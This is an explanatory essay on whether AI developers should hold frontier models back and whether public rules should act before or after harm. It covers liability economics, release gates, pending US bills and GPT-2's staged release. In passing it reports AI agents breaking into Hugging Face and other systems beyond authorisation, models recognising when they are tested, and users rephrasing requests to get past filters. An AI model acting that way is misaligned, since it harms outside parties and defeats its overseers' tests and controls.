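# Holding AI Models Back Before Release, and Whether Public Rules Should Wait for Harm

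## What it means to act before harm or after it

Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, now often test, restrict or delay a model before release. A very capable model can help a user break into computer networks or build a biological weapon, and some models have taken harmful actions that nobody asked for. Governments disagree over how to respond. Some want anticipatory (*ex ante*) rules, which bind developers before any harm has occurred. Others prefer after-the-event (*ex post*) rules, which impose penalties, orders or liability once harm has occurred or been shown.

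At the end of November 2026 the leading American firms were holding models back on their own judgement, and no federal statute required them to seek approval before a release. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI had withheld a new model in September. Scripps News reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic had paused some releases and put off training its next model. President Trump's executive order of 2 June lets developers show new models to the government early, but MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that it expressly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a leading House bill on frontier models was still under revision. Nothing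 changed in the first days of December. The three AI measures that Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* as bound for the annual defence bill restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, not model releases.

### One model, from training to open weights

Suppose one of these companies builds a new model. The company starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict vast amounts of text. This sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Next is reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards success. The model can already harm outsiders at this stage, because developers give models tools and test whether they can hack. In July 2026 an autonomous agent built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI, during an internal evaluation.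 OpenAI had not released the model involved, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Before release, the developer is usually the only party that can stop the model, and may be the only one that knows it exists. The developer can halt the run and delete the weights, but it cannot undo a break-in or recall stolen copies of the weights.

The next stage is internal deployment, the developer's use of the model inside the company. Staff have it write code and do research, some of it on the model's own successor. The company could be harmed, and so could anyone whose systems the model can reach. Managers can withdraw the model quickly, but the code it wrote stays in use, as does whatever it contributed to the next model. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's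 chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company limited staff use of one frontier model while it strengthened its controls. Amodei wants the law to require companies to assess risks before training and again before internal deployment, and to let regulators block either step (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

Many models then go only to selected users, a stage called limited access. More people could now misuse the model, but the developer knows who each customer is and can close an account. At this stage, the framework in the June executive order would let a developer give the government up to 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it. Officials could test the model and raise concerns in that time, but they could not forbid the next step.

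After general release, anyone with an account can use the model, and a malicious user could target anyone. The developer relies on misuse classifiers, programs that screen requests and answers for dangerous content. It still controls the computers that hold the model's weights, so it can tighten those filters or withdraw the model, and a public authority with the legal power could order it to do so. Withdrawal becomes more disruptive as businesses build on the model, and it does not undo harm already done.

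Some developers go further and publish the weights, which is the one step that nobody can reverse. Anyone can then copy the model, run it on private machines and retrain it to remove its safeguards. The developer can stop distributing the file but cannot recall the copies, so a shutdown order addressed to the developer would not affect them.

A release gate is a point at which a model must meet stated conditions before more people may use it. Most public argument concerns the gate before general release. An opinion article in the Observer compares that gate to drug approval, where laboratories may experiment freely but a drug must be tested before it reaches pharmacies. The comparison suits misuse by customers but fits the Hugging Face breach poorly, because a drug candidate does not leave the laboratory by itself. A gate before general release would also have come too late to prevent that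 breach.

### Who acts, and when

Either the firm or a public authority can act before harm or after it. The two examples in the top row happened. Those in the bottom row come from bills pending in Congress in November 2026.

| | Before harm | After harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm** | OpenAI keeps GPT-6.1 Astra from the public because the model fell short of its safety standard | OpenAI pauses training after its agents enter government websites without authorisation |
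| **Public authority** | The National Security Agency reviews a model before its developer may release it | A court holds a developer liable for a hack by its AI agent |

The National Security Agency example comes from the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November. The agency would have 30 days for its review and could take 30 more. According to MeriTalk, developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. The liability example represents two bills, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, which appear in the law firm Crowell & Moring's survey *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

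Some measures fit more than one category. OpenAI's September pause came after one set of intrusions and before any that the next training run might have caused, so whether it came before or after harm depends on which harm is meant. A single statute can also act both before and after harm. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to maintain a working way to shut their systems down, and would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after certain incidents. The duty to maintain the switch would apply from the start. If a company neglected that duty and was fined before any harm occurred, the fine would be pre-harm enforcement, which means a penalty or order for inadequate precautions where no harm has occurred.

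Whether firms should hold models back and whether public rules should wait for harm are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. A person can answer yes or no to each, so there are four possible positions.

Amodei says firms should hold models back and rules should not wait for harm. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes him asking for "regulation in addition to existing product liability rules, not either alone". Someone else may welcome the same restraint but conclude that it makes early rules unnecessary. The voluntary arrangements of 2026 fit that view, since several top AI companies signed an agreement with Trump to police themselves, while Trump declared his opposition to AI guardrails.

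A person can also consistently want early rules without asking any single firm to hold back first. *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement OpenAI published on 30 November, gives the reasoning, although OpenAI itself had paused. In it, the company complains that it bore "a real competitive cost" without knowing whether other laboratories kept to comparable standards. If restraint mainly gives the market to less careful rivals, the remedy is a rule that binds everyone. Finally, a person who thinks the dangers are exaggerated can want firms to release their models and courts to deal with whatever goes wrong. A company's decision to delay a model therefore cannot settle what the law should do, because one person may take it as proof that the system works and another as an admission that the danger is real.

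### Verification, containment, pausing and withholding

Companies use "safety measures" and "pause" for several different precautions, and news reports sometimes confuse them. Anthropic, for example, delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by six weeks and separately put a hold on releasing new models, with no fixed end. Johnson presented the six-week delay as a delay to a model's public release.

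**Verification** means checking whether a claim about a model or a company is true. In third-party evaluation, an outside body does the checking. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, SecureBio and Accenture what it calls "employee-like access", though thezvi says the laboratories have not delivered the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Good verification can expose a hidden fault or a false assurance, but it stops nothing unless somebody with authority acts on the finding. It also depends on what the evaluator is allowed to see. Amodei concedes of Anthropic's own long risk reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit", a line Ball (2026) singles out in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

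**Containment** covers the technical measures that keep a model under test from affecting systems outside the test. It is the only one of the four that acts directly on a model while it runs, and it would have prevented the 2026 break-ins had it held. It fails through ordinary mistakes. When Meta's Muse model hacked another company during a cybersecurity test, Meta blamed a misconfiguration that let the model onto the internet, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Developers therefore add monitoring. Liu's *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of suspicious activity. OpenAI estimates that the system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the activity it watches. Such an alarm can limit an intrusion, but a fast agent may already have done its damage. Containment also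 does not help against customers who misuse a released model, because they have legitimate access to it.

**Pausing** stops or postpones development work, usually a training run. It delays the arrival of a more dangerous model and frees people and computers for safety work, but it does not affect existing models or stop competitors. A pause may also be partial. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic continued small-scale internal research during its delay. Pauses are especially hard for outsiders to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, yet accepts that the company postponed something, because its share prospectus mentioned a similar delay and a false prospectus carries legal risk under securities law.

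**Withholding** is a developer's choice not to make a finished model generally available. It keeps the model from criminals and careless users among the public. But staff can still use the model, thieves can steal it, and it can escape from a test. Withholding also stops working once a rival releases an equally capable model.

### Three things called evidence

Both sides say they want decisions to rest on evidence, but they often mean different things by "evidence". The narrowest meaning is demonstrated harm, where an identifiable person or organisation has suffered a loss, as Hugging Face did. Demonstrated dangerous capability means that a model has been shown, usually in a test, to be able to do something harmful, whether or not it has hurt anyone. Forecast risk is about what an existing model may do later, or what a future model may be able to do.

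OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 drew on the first two. It slowed training because of the Hugging Face breach and because Astra, the unreleased predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra, might have reached the "critical" level for cyber capability in OpenAI's own safety framework. That level is a capability threshold, a degree of dangerous ability, defined in advance, that triggers stronger safeguards. An if-then commitment is a promise to apply those safeguards or halt once a model crosses the threshold. Anthropic's November delay rested on a forecast. Amodei said the company wanted better protection in place before it trained a stronger model, and that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay. His September essay had mixed the kinds. Ball identifies two reasons in it, the Hugging Face attack and the prospect of AI systems improving their own successors.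 Amodei extrapolated from the attack to what a more capable swarm of agents could do, and a critic can reject that extrapolation while accepting every fact about the attack.

The pending bills also differ in the kind of evidence that would prompt action. Under the American AI Security Act, reviewers would look for evidence of capability, examining whether a model could enable serious cyber threats or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would as introduced allow an emergency order against a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", which is a short-term forecast. The shutdown power in the AI Kill Switch Act would apply only after an incident outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Lieu and Moran introduced that bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The breach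 would probably not have qualified under the bill's wording, because it began inside a test and involved an unreleased model.

Each kind of evidence has a weakness. Harm that has already happened is the hardest to dispute, but it comes too late for anyone already hurt, which matters most when a step cannot be undone. A capability test can miss an ability that users later find, and a positive result does not show whether anyone would use the ability. Forecasts leave the most time to act but are the easiest to distort. Liu reports that some online commentators suspect a company could call a pause a safety measure when its training run had gone badly, and outsiders would struggle to tell the difference.

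### Training compute as a legal yardstick

A rule that binds developers before harm must define in advance which models it covers. Legislators often use training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Developers can estimate it before training begins, when there is no model to test, and a compute threshold exempts small companies. The threshold can be a number of calculations or their cost. The AI Kill Switch Act uses cost, and would cover a system whose training cost more than $100 million in computing at American cloud prices. If the operator offers the system to others, the Act would apply only if the operator had also earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. A new model has no revenue from the previous year, so unless regulators treated it as a version of an older system, the revenue test would exempt it when its abilities are least known.

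The relationship between the compute used to train a model and the model's abilities keeps changing. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that much of the recent acceleration in AI research appears to come from using compute more efficiently. If the cost of reaching a given ability halved every year, a model that cost $100 million to train could be matched two years later for $25 million, far below the bill's threshold.

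OpenAI has proposed measuring the model itself, by its perplexity. This is a score for how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words), where p_i is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i ).

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and lower perplexity means better prediction. Perplexity reflects efficiency gains that a compute threshold misses. But scores also depend on how a developer divides text into tokens and what data it uses, so they are hard to compare across companies. Perplexity also captures only pretraining. As thezvi notes, GPT-5.2 is far more capable than GPT-4, which came almost three years earlier, but the two differ little on OpenAI's published graph because most of the progress between them came from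 later training and from teaching models to reason at length. A legal threshold based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal. OpenAI recommends using perplexity alongside other evaluations.

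## The arguments for acting early and for waiting

Anyone who writes a compute or perplexity threshold into law has to guess which models will be dangerous. A court can wait to see which ones cause harm, but then it acts too late to prevent it. Economists studied this trade-off for car accidents, pollution and drugs long before language models existed. The standard comparison of liability and safety regulation comes from Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School. In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984, Shavell examined when society should rely on each.

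### Shavell's four factors

The reasoning starts from an ideal case, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out in symbols. Let x be what a company spends on precautions, p(x) the probability of an accident given those precautions, and h the harm an accident would do. Society does best when the total

x + p(x)h

is as small as possible. A company that must always pay for the harm it causes faces this same total as its own expected bill. It therefore takes the right precautions without a regulator having to work out what they are. How far real life falls short of this, and whether regulation would do better, depends on four factors.

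The choice between liability and rules set in advance depends partly on who knows more about the risk. Liability leaves the choice of precautions to the company, which makes sense if the company understands its activity better than officials do. AI developers usually know more about their models, since they run the tests and hold the logs. But a developer can know its model well and still misjudge the danger, as OpenAI did with the test that led to the Hugging Face breach. Security agencies may know more about who is trying to build a weapon, or which networks would fail under attack. Officials can also learn more by requiring developers to report what they find.

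Another factor is whether the injurer can pay. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models an injurer whose assets are smaller than the loss it might cause. Such an injurer cannot lose more than it owns, so it ignores any harm beyond that amount and takes too little care. The largest AI developers could pay for the damage from a serious network intrusion, but a start-up with one good model might not be able to, and no company could pay for the damage from a pandemic.

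Even a rich company may avoid paying damages, because victims have to learn that an AI model contributed to their loss, identify the developer and prove the connection. Hugging Face could name the company responsible once OpenAI had disclosed its role. But a person who loses savings to a thief may never find out that a chatbot wrote the thief's code, let alone which one. If the developer had published the model's weights and someone else had removed the safeguards, the developer would argue that that person caused the harm.

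Liability is usually cheaper to administer than regulation. A court examines a company's precautions only if harm occurs, while a regulator ordinarily has to check them either way (Shavell, 2012). The saving is large when the law covers millions of drivers. It is smaller for frontier AI because a regulator would have only a few developers to watch, although it would need expensive specialists.

Knowledge and administrative cost therefore favour liability, but less clearly for AI than for ordinary accidents. The other two factors favour regulation, more strongly as the possible harm grows. Shavell thought societies had, broadly speaking, already divided things sensibly, leaving typical accidents mainly to the courts and directly regulating serious hazards to health and the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) found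 that neither is enough alone and that using both is generally better, because regulators know too little about the risk, and companies that may escape suit or be unable to pay have too little reason to take care. Amodei's request for regulation on top of product liability follows the same logic.

### What solvency and accurate tests are worth

Some invented figures show how much these factors matter. A developer has a finished model with a 2 per cent chance of causing $10bn of harm. Delaying release for further testing would cost $60m and cut the chance to 1 per cent. Expected harm would fall by $100m, so society would gain $40m overall. The table shows total expected costs in millions of dollars. Where the developer decides whether to delay, the second number in each sum is the damages it expects to pay.

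| Whose costs | Release now | Delay and test | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | 0 + 200 = 200 | 60 + 100 = 160 | Delay |
| Developer that always pays in full | 0 + 200 = 200 | 60 + 100 = 160 | Delay |
| Developer with $1bn to lose | 0 + 20 = 20 | 60 + 10 = 70 | Release |
| Solvent developer that courts would hold liable half the time | 0 + 100 = 100 | 60 + 50 = 110 | Release |

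The developer with $1bn to lose saves only $10m by waiting, and the solvent developer that might escape liability saves $50m. Both know exactly how dangerous the model is and release it anyway, so better information would not change their decision.

Waiting benefits the developer financially only if the amount it could lose, multiplied by the chance that a court holds it liable, exceeds $6bn. Limited assets and uncertain liability can together lead a developer to release even when neither would do so alone. A developer with $8bn to lose would wait if it were certain to be held liable, because waiting would save it an expected $80m. A developer able to pay the full $10bn would wait if the chance of liability were 70 per cent, because its expected saving would be $70m. A developer with $8bn to lose and a 70 per cent chance of liability would release, because its expected saving would be only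 $56m, less than waiting would cost.

Courts could award double damages to make up for the cases that victims never bring. That would persuade the solvent developer in the table, provided it could pay $20bn, but would make no difference to the developer with $1bn. Compulsory insurance might help in the second case, if insurers could price a kind of accident they have almost no experience with.

Regulation fails in a different way, by delaying safe models along with dangerous ones. Suppose ten models are ready for release, only one is dangerous in the way described, and officials cannot tell which. A rule that delays all ten costs $600m and still prevents only $100m of expected harm. If officials could identify the dangerous model, they would delay only that one, at a cost of $60m, and society would be $40m better off than with no rule. If they also delayed one safe model by mistake, the cost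 would rise to $120m and society would be $20m worse off than with no rule.

On these figures, at least six in every ten models that a test flags must really be dangerous. This standard is hard to meet when dangerous models are rare. If there are nine safe models for each dangerous one, a test that catches every dangerous model can wrongly flag only about 7 per cent of the safe ones, and a test that catches half of the dangerous models can wrongly flag fewer than 4 per cent.

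Current tests give little reason to expect such accuracy. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. It also finds that models now more often recognise when they are being tested, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed.

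A rule delaying all ten models would be worthwhile, even without a screen, if each delay cost less than $10m or the possible harm exceeded $60bn. The developer with $1bn to lose would still save only $10m by waiting. Larger harms therefore strengthen the case for even a crude rule, and they make liability less useful because fewer companies could pay. Liability works best when the harm is moderate and the company responsible can pay for it and is likely to face a claim.

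### Whether waiting brings knowledge

These calculations treat the probabilities as known. Nobody knows them for a new technology, so the case for waiting depends largely on whether waiting would reveal them in time. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can change it easily but does not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recalled an early British royal commission on the motor car, whose members thought the most serious problem was dust from untarred roads. He thought society should prefer decisions that are easy to correct, rather than try to forecast better.

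Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma", which arises mainly because AI systems improve quickly while researchers need time to collect and assess evidence about their effects. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Waiting may not resolve the dilemma, because developers may have moved on to the next model by the time the evidence on one is in. The 2026 edition, which recommends no policy, covers evidence published before December 2025, more than half a year before the Hugging Face breach.

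Companies already face the same dilemma. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. They added the safeguards without evidence of harm or confirmation that the models could provide such help.

Rules can also become entrenched. In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a chartered engineer who writes as prof serious (2026) observes that changing a regulation may be considerably easier than undoing its technical consequences. If a law leads every developer to build its systems the same way, those systems may outlast the law.

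The value of waiting therefore depends on which decisions can be reversed. The American economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher formalized this idea in 1974 for cases such as building on a wilderness. Postponing a permanent step preserves the chance to decide later with better information, and that chance is itself valuable.

Suppose a model is worth $300m to society if it is safe. There is a 2 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case it brings no benefit and does $10bn of harm. Six months of study would settle the question and cost $60m. Publishing the weights today has an expected value of $94m, which is 98 per cent of $300m minus 2 per cent of $10bn. Studying the model first, and publishing only if it is safe, has an expected value of $234m, so waiting is better.

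Now suppose that the developer keeps the weights and sells access instead, and that it could withdraw a dangerous model after $1bn of harm. Releasing the model today is then worth $274m, so six months of study would be a mistake. The model and the probabilities are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether the developer can withdraw the model.

Delaying a release helps only if somebody uses the time to learn. Some faults appear only when people use a model, which is an argument for limited access, since a few customers may reveal those faults early. Delay can also do permanent harm. If a model would have helped to find a treatment sooner, some patients will die before the treatment is available.

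### Permission by default

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, made the best-known argument for waiting in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He argues that people should be free to try new technologies and business models unless someone makes a compelling case that serious harm will follow. If policymakers plan around the worst outcomes, he says, many of the best ones will never happen. Hardly anyone notices that loss, because a product that was never built has no users to miss it. His favourite example is the commercial internet, which American policymakers mostly left alone in the 1990s while courts and consumer-protection agencies dealt with problems as they arose.

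Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied similar reasoning to AI in a 2024 post. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes him as saying that lawmakers should leave existing regulation in place until they understand AI's "marginal risks", meaning the risks beyond those of ordinary computer systems.

The internet example is persuasive for harms like those the early internet caused, most of which courts could compensate. It is much less persuasive for harm that would bankrupt the company responsible or that nobody could reverse. Thierer's exception for serious harm covers such cases in principle, but it does not specify how strong the evidence must be or who must gather it. If only the developer has the test results, critics cannot make a compelling case until it shares them. Casado's condition has the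 same problem, since outsiders cannot measure marginal risk without access to the models.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, are also wary of drastic early rules, for other reasons. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society only as organisations adopted them. They argue that adoption is slow where mistakes are dangerous, so people have time to notice problems and respond. They also doubt that developers can prevent misuse by changing the model, because a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a salesman or a fraudster. They put more trust in defences such as email filters. They want governments to make society more resilient, but oppose restricting who may build powerful models. They argue that such restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies,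 and would do more harm than good if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

The Hugging Face breach is a problem for the argument from slow adoption, because a model with no customers harmed another company. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the remedy was better security at both companies, which is the kind of ordinary precaution they favour.

Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's arguments is harder to answer. Their earlier book, *AI Snake Oil*, which Casper and colleagues quote, dismisses estimates of the risk from artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) because "we have no past data to calibrate our predictions". The 2 per cent in the examples above can be defended only as an illustration. A legislature that waits is still betting that the true figure is low. But the lack of data is a strong objection to expensive rules that make sense only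 if one particular estimate is right. It is a much weaker objection to cheap measures that would be useful whether the risk is large or small. Narayanan and Kapoor support some of these, including closer monitoring of how AI fails in use.

### How much evidence a rule needs

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors, several of them leading AI academics, wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy, the evidence for the risks behind it should meet a high standard. This principle is persuasive because a ban imposes the same burdens whether or not the danger is real. They proposed classifying the ways AI could cause harm, measuring how much risk AI adds in each, listing the possible policies, and drawing up a plan that matches policies to circumstances.

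Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence does not build up impartially while lawmakers wait. Companies decide what to disclose. After Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report explaining them. Researchers tend to study what they can easily measure, so they learn more about openly prejudiced statements than about subtler bias. A good safety record can also mislead, as it did with the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine missions before it was destroyed during its tenth launch.

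Casper and colleagues also think that calls for more evidence often serve to delay regulation. They place a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing a California AI bill beside 1965 testimony on tobacco and a 1990 paper on climate change, and invite readers to guess which is which. The three are hard to tell apart. But similar wording does not show that the risks are similar, and people have also asked for more evidence about dangers that turned out not to exist. Casper and colleagues also complain that the essay did not disclose the business affiliations of five of its seventeen authors, one of whom was a vice-president at Meta. The essay should have disclosed these affiliations, but they do not refute its argument.

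Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement for nutrition labels is a process rule. They accept that ignorance can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but argue that it is also a reason to adopt process rules now, because process rules produce the missing information.

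Casper and colleagues list 15 measures for AI that a government could adopt without first deciding which risks are real. Under these measures, developers would register frontier models, assess their risks, submit to independent assessment and report serious incidents, and the law would protect whistleblowers. When Casper and colleagues compared governments in February 2025, they found that the European Union had fully adopted nine of the 15 and the United States one, a government AI institute.

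Several of these measures would also make liability work better. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the document in court. A company that follows this advice leaves its own managers less informed and makes any future claim harder to prove. If the law required every developer to keep records and let courts compare one developer's records with those of its competitors, a developer with poor records would be at a disadvantage.

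The figures used earlier support process rules as long as the rules are cheap. Suppose that registering a model and reporting its test results cost $1m. Covering all ten models would then cost $10m, and the rule would break even if it cut the chance of the $10bn harm from 2 per cent to 1.9 per cent. At that price, a false alarm hardly matters. But an independent assessment costs far more, and if the developer must wait for the result, the delay costs as much as any other. Casper and colleagues respond that major developers have already promised to take the most burdensome steps, but that doesn't help a smaller company that made no such promise.

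The two groups hold similar positions in practice. Bommasani and his co-authors reserve their high standard for policy that is hard to undo. In their essay they also call for incident reporting and monitoring, but don't say what regulators should do. In a later version, which *Science* published in 2025, they wrote that policy should speed up the production of evidence. The groups still disagree, mostly over whether governments should compel companies to provide that evidence.

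### Acting on speculative harm

In an essay published on 4 October 2026, prof serious argues against rules based on guesses about what AI might do. The main objection is that such rules can be circular, because uncertainty is used to justify a restriction that then prevents the experiments that would reduce it. prof serious also argues that these rules may protect established companies from new competitors, and that lawmakers who have passed an ambitious law may stop looking for less dramatic problems that already exist.

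As an alternative, prof serious proposes an observatory that would collect data on how people use AI and on incidents and near misses. It would report directly to bodies that could quickly order changes to a system or restrict a particular use. Officials could act on evidence from tests and near misses before anyone suffered, but a legislature would first have to give them those powers and the right to the data. The proposal is therefore itself a rule made before harm occurs, though it leaves the choice of remedy until the evidence arrives.

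Esmer and Ozel (2026), in *The AI Regulation Fight Is About Speed. It Should Be About Measurement*, also want better information, from a standardised and independently verified system for tracking AI's harms. Such a system could show whether known problems were growing, but it would help least with the catastrophes that most worry supporters of early rules, because it could not record a kind of harm that had never happened.

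Supporters of acting on forecasts can point to the ozone layer. Casper and colleagues quote *Merchants of Doubt*, a history by Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, on how scientists predicted damage to it before anybody had detected any. The prediction gave people a reason to look. The people running an observatory also need predictions to decide what to measure. But the ozone forecast was unusually specific, naming certain chemicals and a reaction that researchers could test. Forecasts about AI systems that improve their own successors are much vaguer, which makes them a better reason to investigate than to prohibit.

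### Restraint without new rules

The case for leaving restraint to the companies is that developers know their models best and can act within hours. They also have good reasons to be careful, since customers may leave after an accident and courts can already award damages. A new law would burden companies whose models are safe, and legislators would struggle to keep it up to date. The voluntary delays of 2026 give this argument some support.

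Competition weakens those reasons. In the earlier example, a developer that always paid for its harm would accept a delay costing $60m to save $100m. If the delay also sends $60m of business to a competitor, the developer's cost rises to $120m, so it releases the model. But if the competitor's product is as good and as safe, those lost sales are not a loss to society, and the delay is still worthwhile. OpenAI complained about this problem with its own pause. A rule that delayed both companies would remove the cost of losing sales to the competitor.

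Existing liability law is also a weaker check than it may appear. Courts usually apply a negligence rule, under which an injurer pays only if it took less care than the court considers due. Strict liability, under which the injurer pays regardless of its precautions, applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives. In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell shows that negligence leads companies to do too much of a risky activity, because a company that takes due care pays nothing for the risk that remains. Liability would therefore give a careful AI developer no financial reason to train fewer models or run fewer agents. Courts would also have to decide what due care means for an autonomous agent, with few earlier cases to guide them.

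Liability can be too strong as well as too weak. Fear of lawsuits may stop a company from pursuing a useful innovation that is worth more to society than to the company itself. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer consider this case and conclude that society can benefit from finding out in advance how risky companies are and setting safety standards on that basis. Compliance would then reduce a company's penalties or, in some situations, protect it from lawsuits altogether. A developer that wants freedom to innovate could therefore have good reason to ask for an early rule. But a standard set too low would also protect a company that could have done more at little cost.

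### Rules sorted by the foresight they demand

Much of the case against early rules applies only to rules that require lawmakers to predict too much, and some early rules require very little prediction.

Liability requires the least foresight from lawmakers. They set rules for who must pay for harm, and a court works out afterwards what went wrong. Developers have to foresee the danger instead, and they have little reason to try if they do not expect to pay.

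Disclosure rules require a little more of lawmakers, who must decide which developers to cover and what they should report, but do not need to know what the danger is. If they choose badly, some companies do unnecessary paperwork. Casper and colleagues defend compute and cost thresholds on this ground. Both are poor measures of danger, but mistakes do little harm when the only consequence is a duty to register.

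Under duties of process, a developer must also take steps such as assessing its model's risks, writing a plan to reduce them or maintaining a way to shut the model down. Lawmakers have to believe that these steps work, but they can leave the details to the developer. A careless developer may then write a worthless plan. If the law lets officials punish that, they have to judge the plan inadequate before any accident has exposed its faults. Anthropic objected to this kind of pre-harm enforcement in 2024.

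Testing against capability thresholds takes much more foresight. Somebody must name the dangerous ability, find a test that detects it, set the limit and decide what happens to a model that exceeds it. An error in any of these can let a dangerous model through or hold up a safe one. How accurate the test must be depends on what a high score triggers, which most proposals for mandatory testing have to specify. If the developer only has to inform officials, a false alarm does little harm, but if a high score blocks the release, the test has to be very accurate.

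Fixed lists of safeguards require the most from lawmakers, who must know both the danger and the remedy, and must expect the remedy to work on models that do not yet exist. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. A law that required today's filters could oblige companies to maintain them long after attackers had learned to avoid them. A fixed list makes more sense for precautions that depend little on what a model can do, such as limits on which employees may copy its weights.

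## Two models held back from the public: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

In February 2019, OpenAI decided to keep the full version of its language model GPT-2 from the public. No law required the company to assess the model before release, and it had no capability threshold of its own, so it relied on judgement. Seven years later, Anthropic also withheld Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at breaking into computers. OpenAI published a small version of GPT-2 on the first day, so thezvi is not quite right in *Claude Mythos* to count GPT-2 and Mythos as the only two models that a developer at first kept from public use altogether.

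### GPT-2 in four stages

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from eight million web pages. It could continue an opening sentence or two for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the model wrote reasonable text about half the time on familiar subjects such as Brexit, did worse on technical ones, and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

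The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages. It therefore withheld the model's weights, training data and training code, though it published a technical paper alongside the small version. It called this an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and said it was not sure the decision was right.

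In May OpenAI moved to a staged release, publishing larger versions as it learned more. The table lists each version's size in parameters, the model's adjustable weights.

| 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | What OpenAI published with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | A list of feared misuses |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Sample outputs from all four sizes, for research on detection |
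| August | 774 million | 50% | First results on whether readers believed the text |
| November | 1,558 million | 100% | A detection program and a review of misuse |

Synced (2019) dates the last release to 5 November, nearly nine months after the announcement.

Each stage was a release gate, but OpenAI never published the conditions for passing it. In May it listed factors it had considered, such as how easily people could use each version, how soon others might build something similar, and what misuse it had seen, but it set no threshold for any of them. Outsiders could not know in advance what result would stop the next stage, so they could not check afterwards whether OpenAI had kept to its plan.

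### What OpenAI learned between stages

In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, Solaiman and colleagues (2019) defended staged release, arguing that it left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. OpenAI did some of this work itself and shared the unreleased model with four research institutions.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's articles. OpenAI reported in its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* that 72 per cent of readers in one group judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real *New York Times* articles. A person generated the samples and chose which to show, to imitate a disinformation team that discards its weaker output. The 72 per cent figure therefore measures a person working with the model, and probably overstates what the model could do alone.

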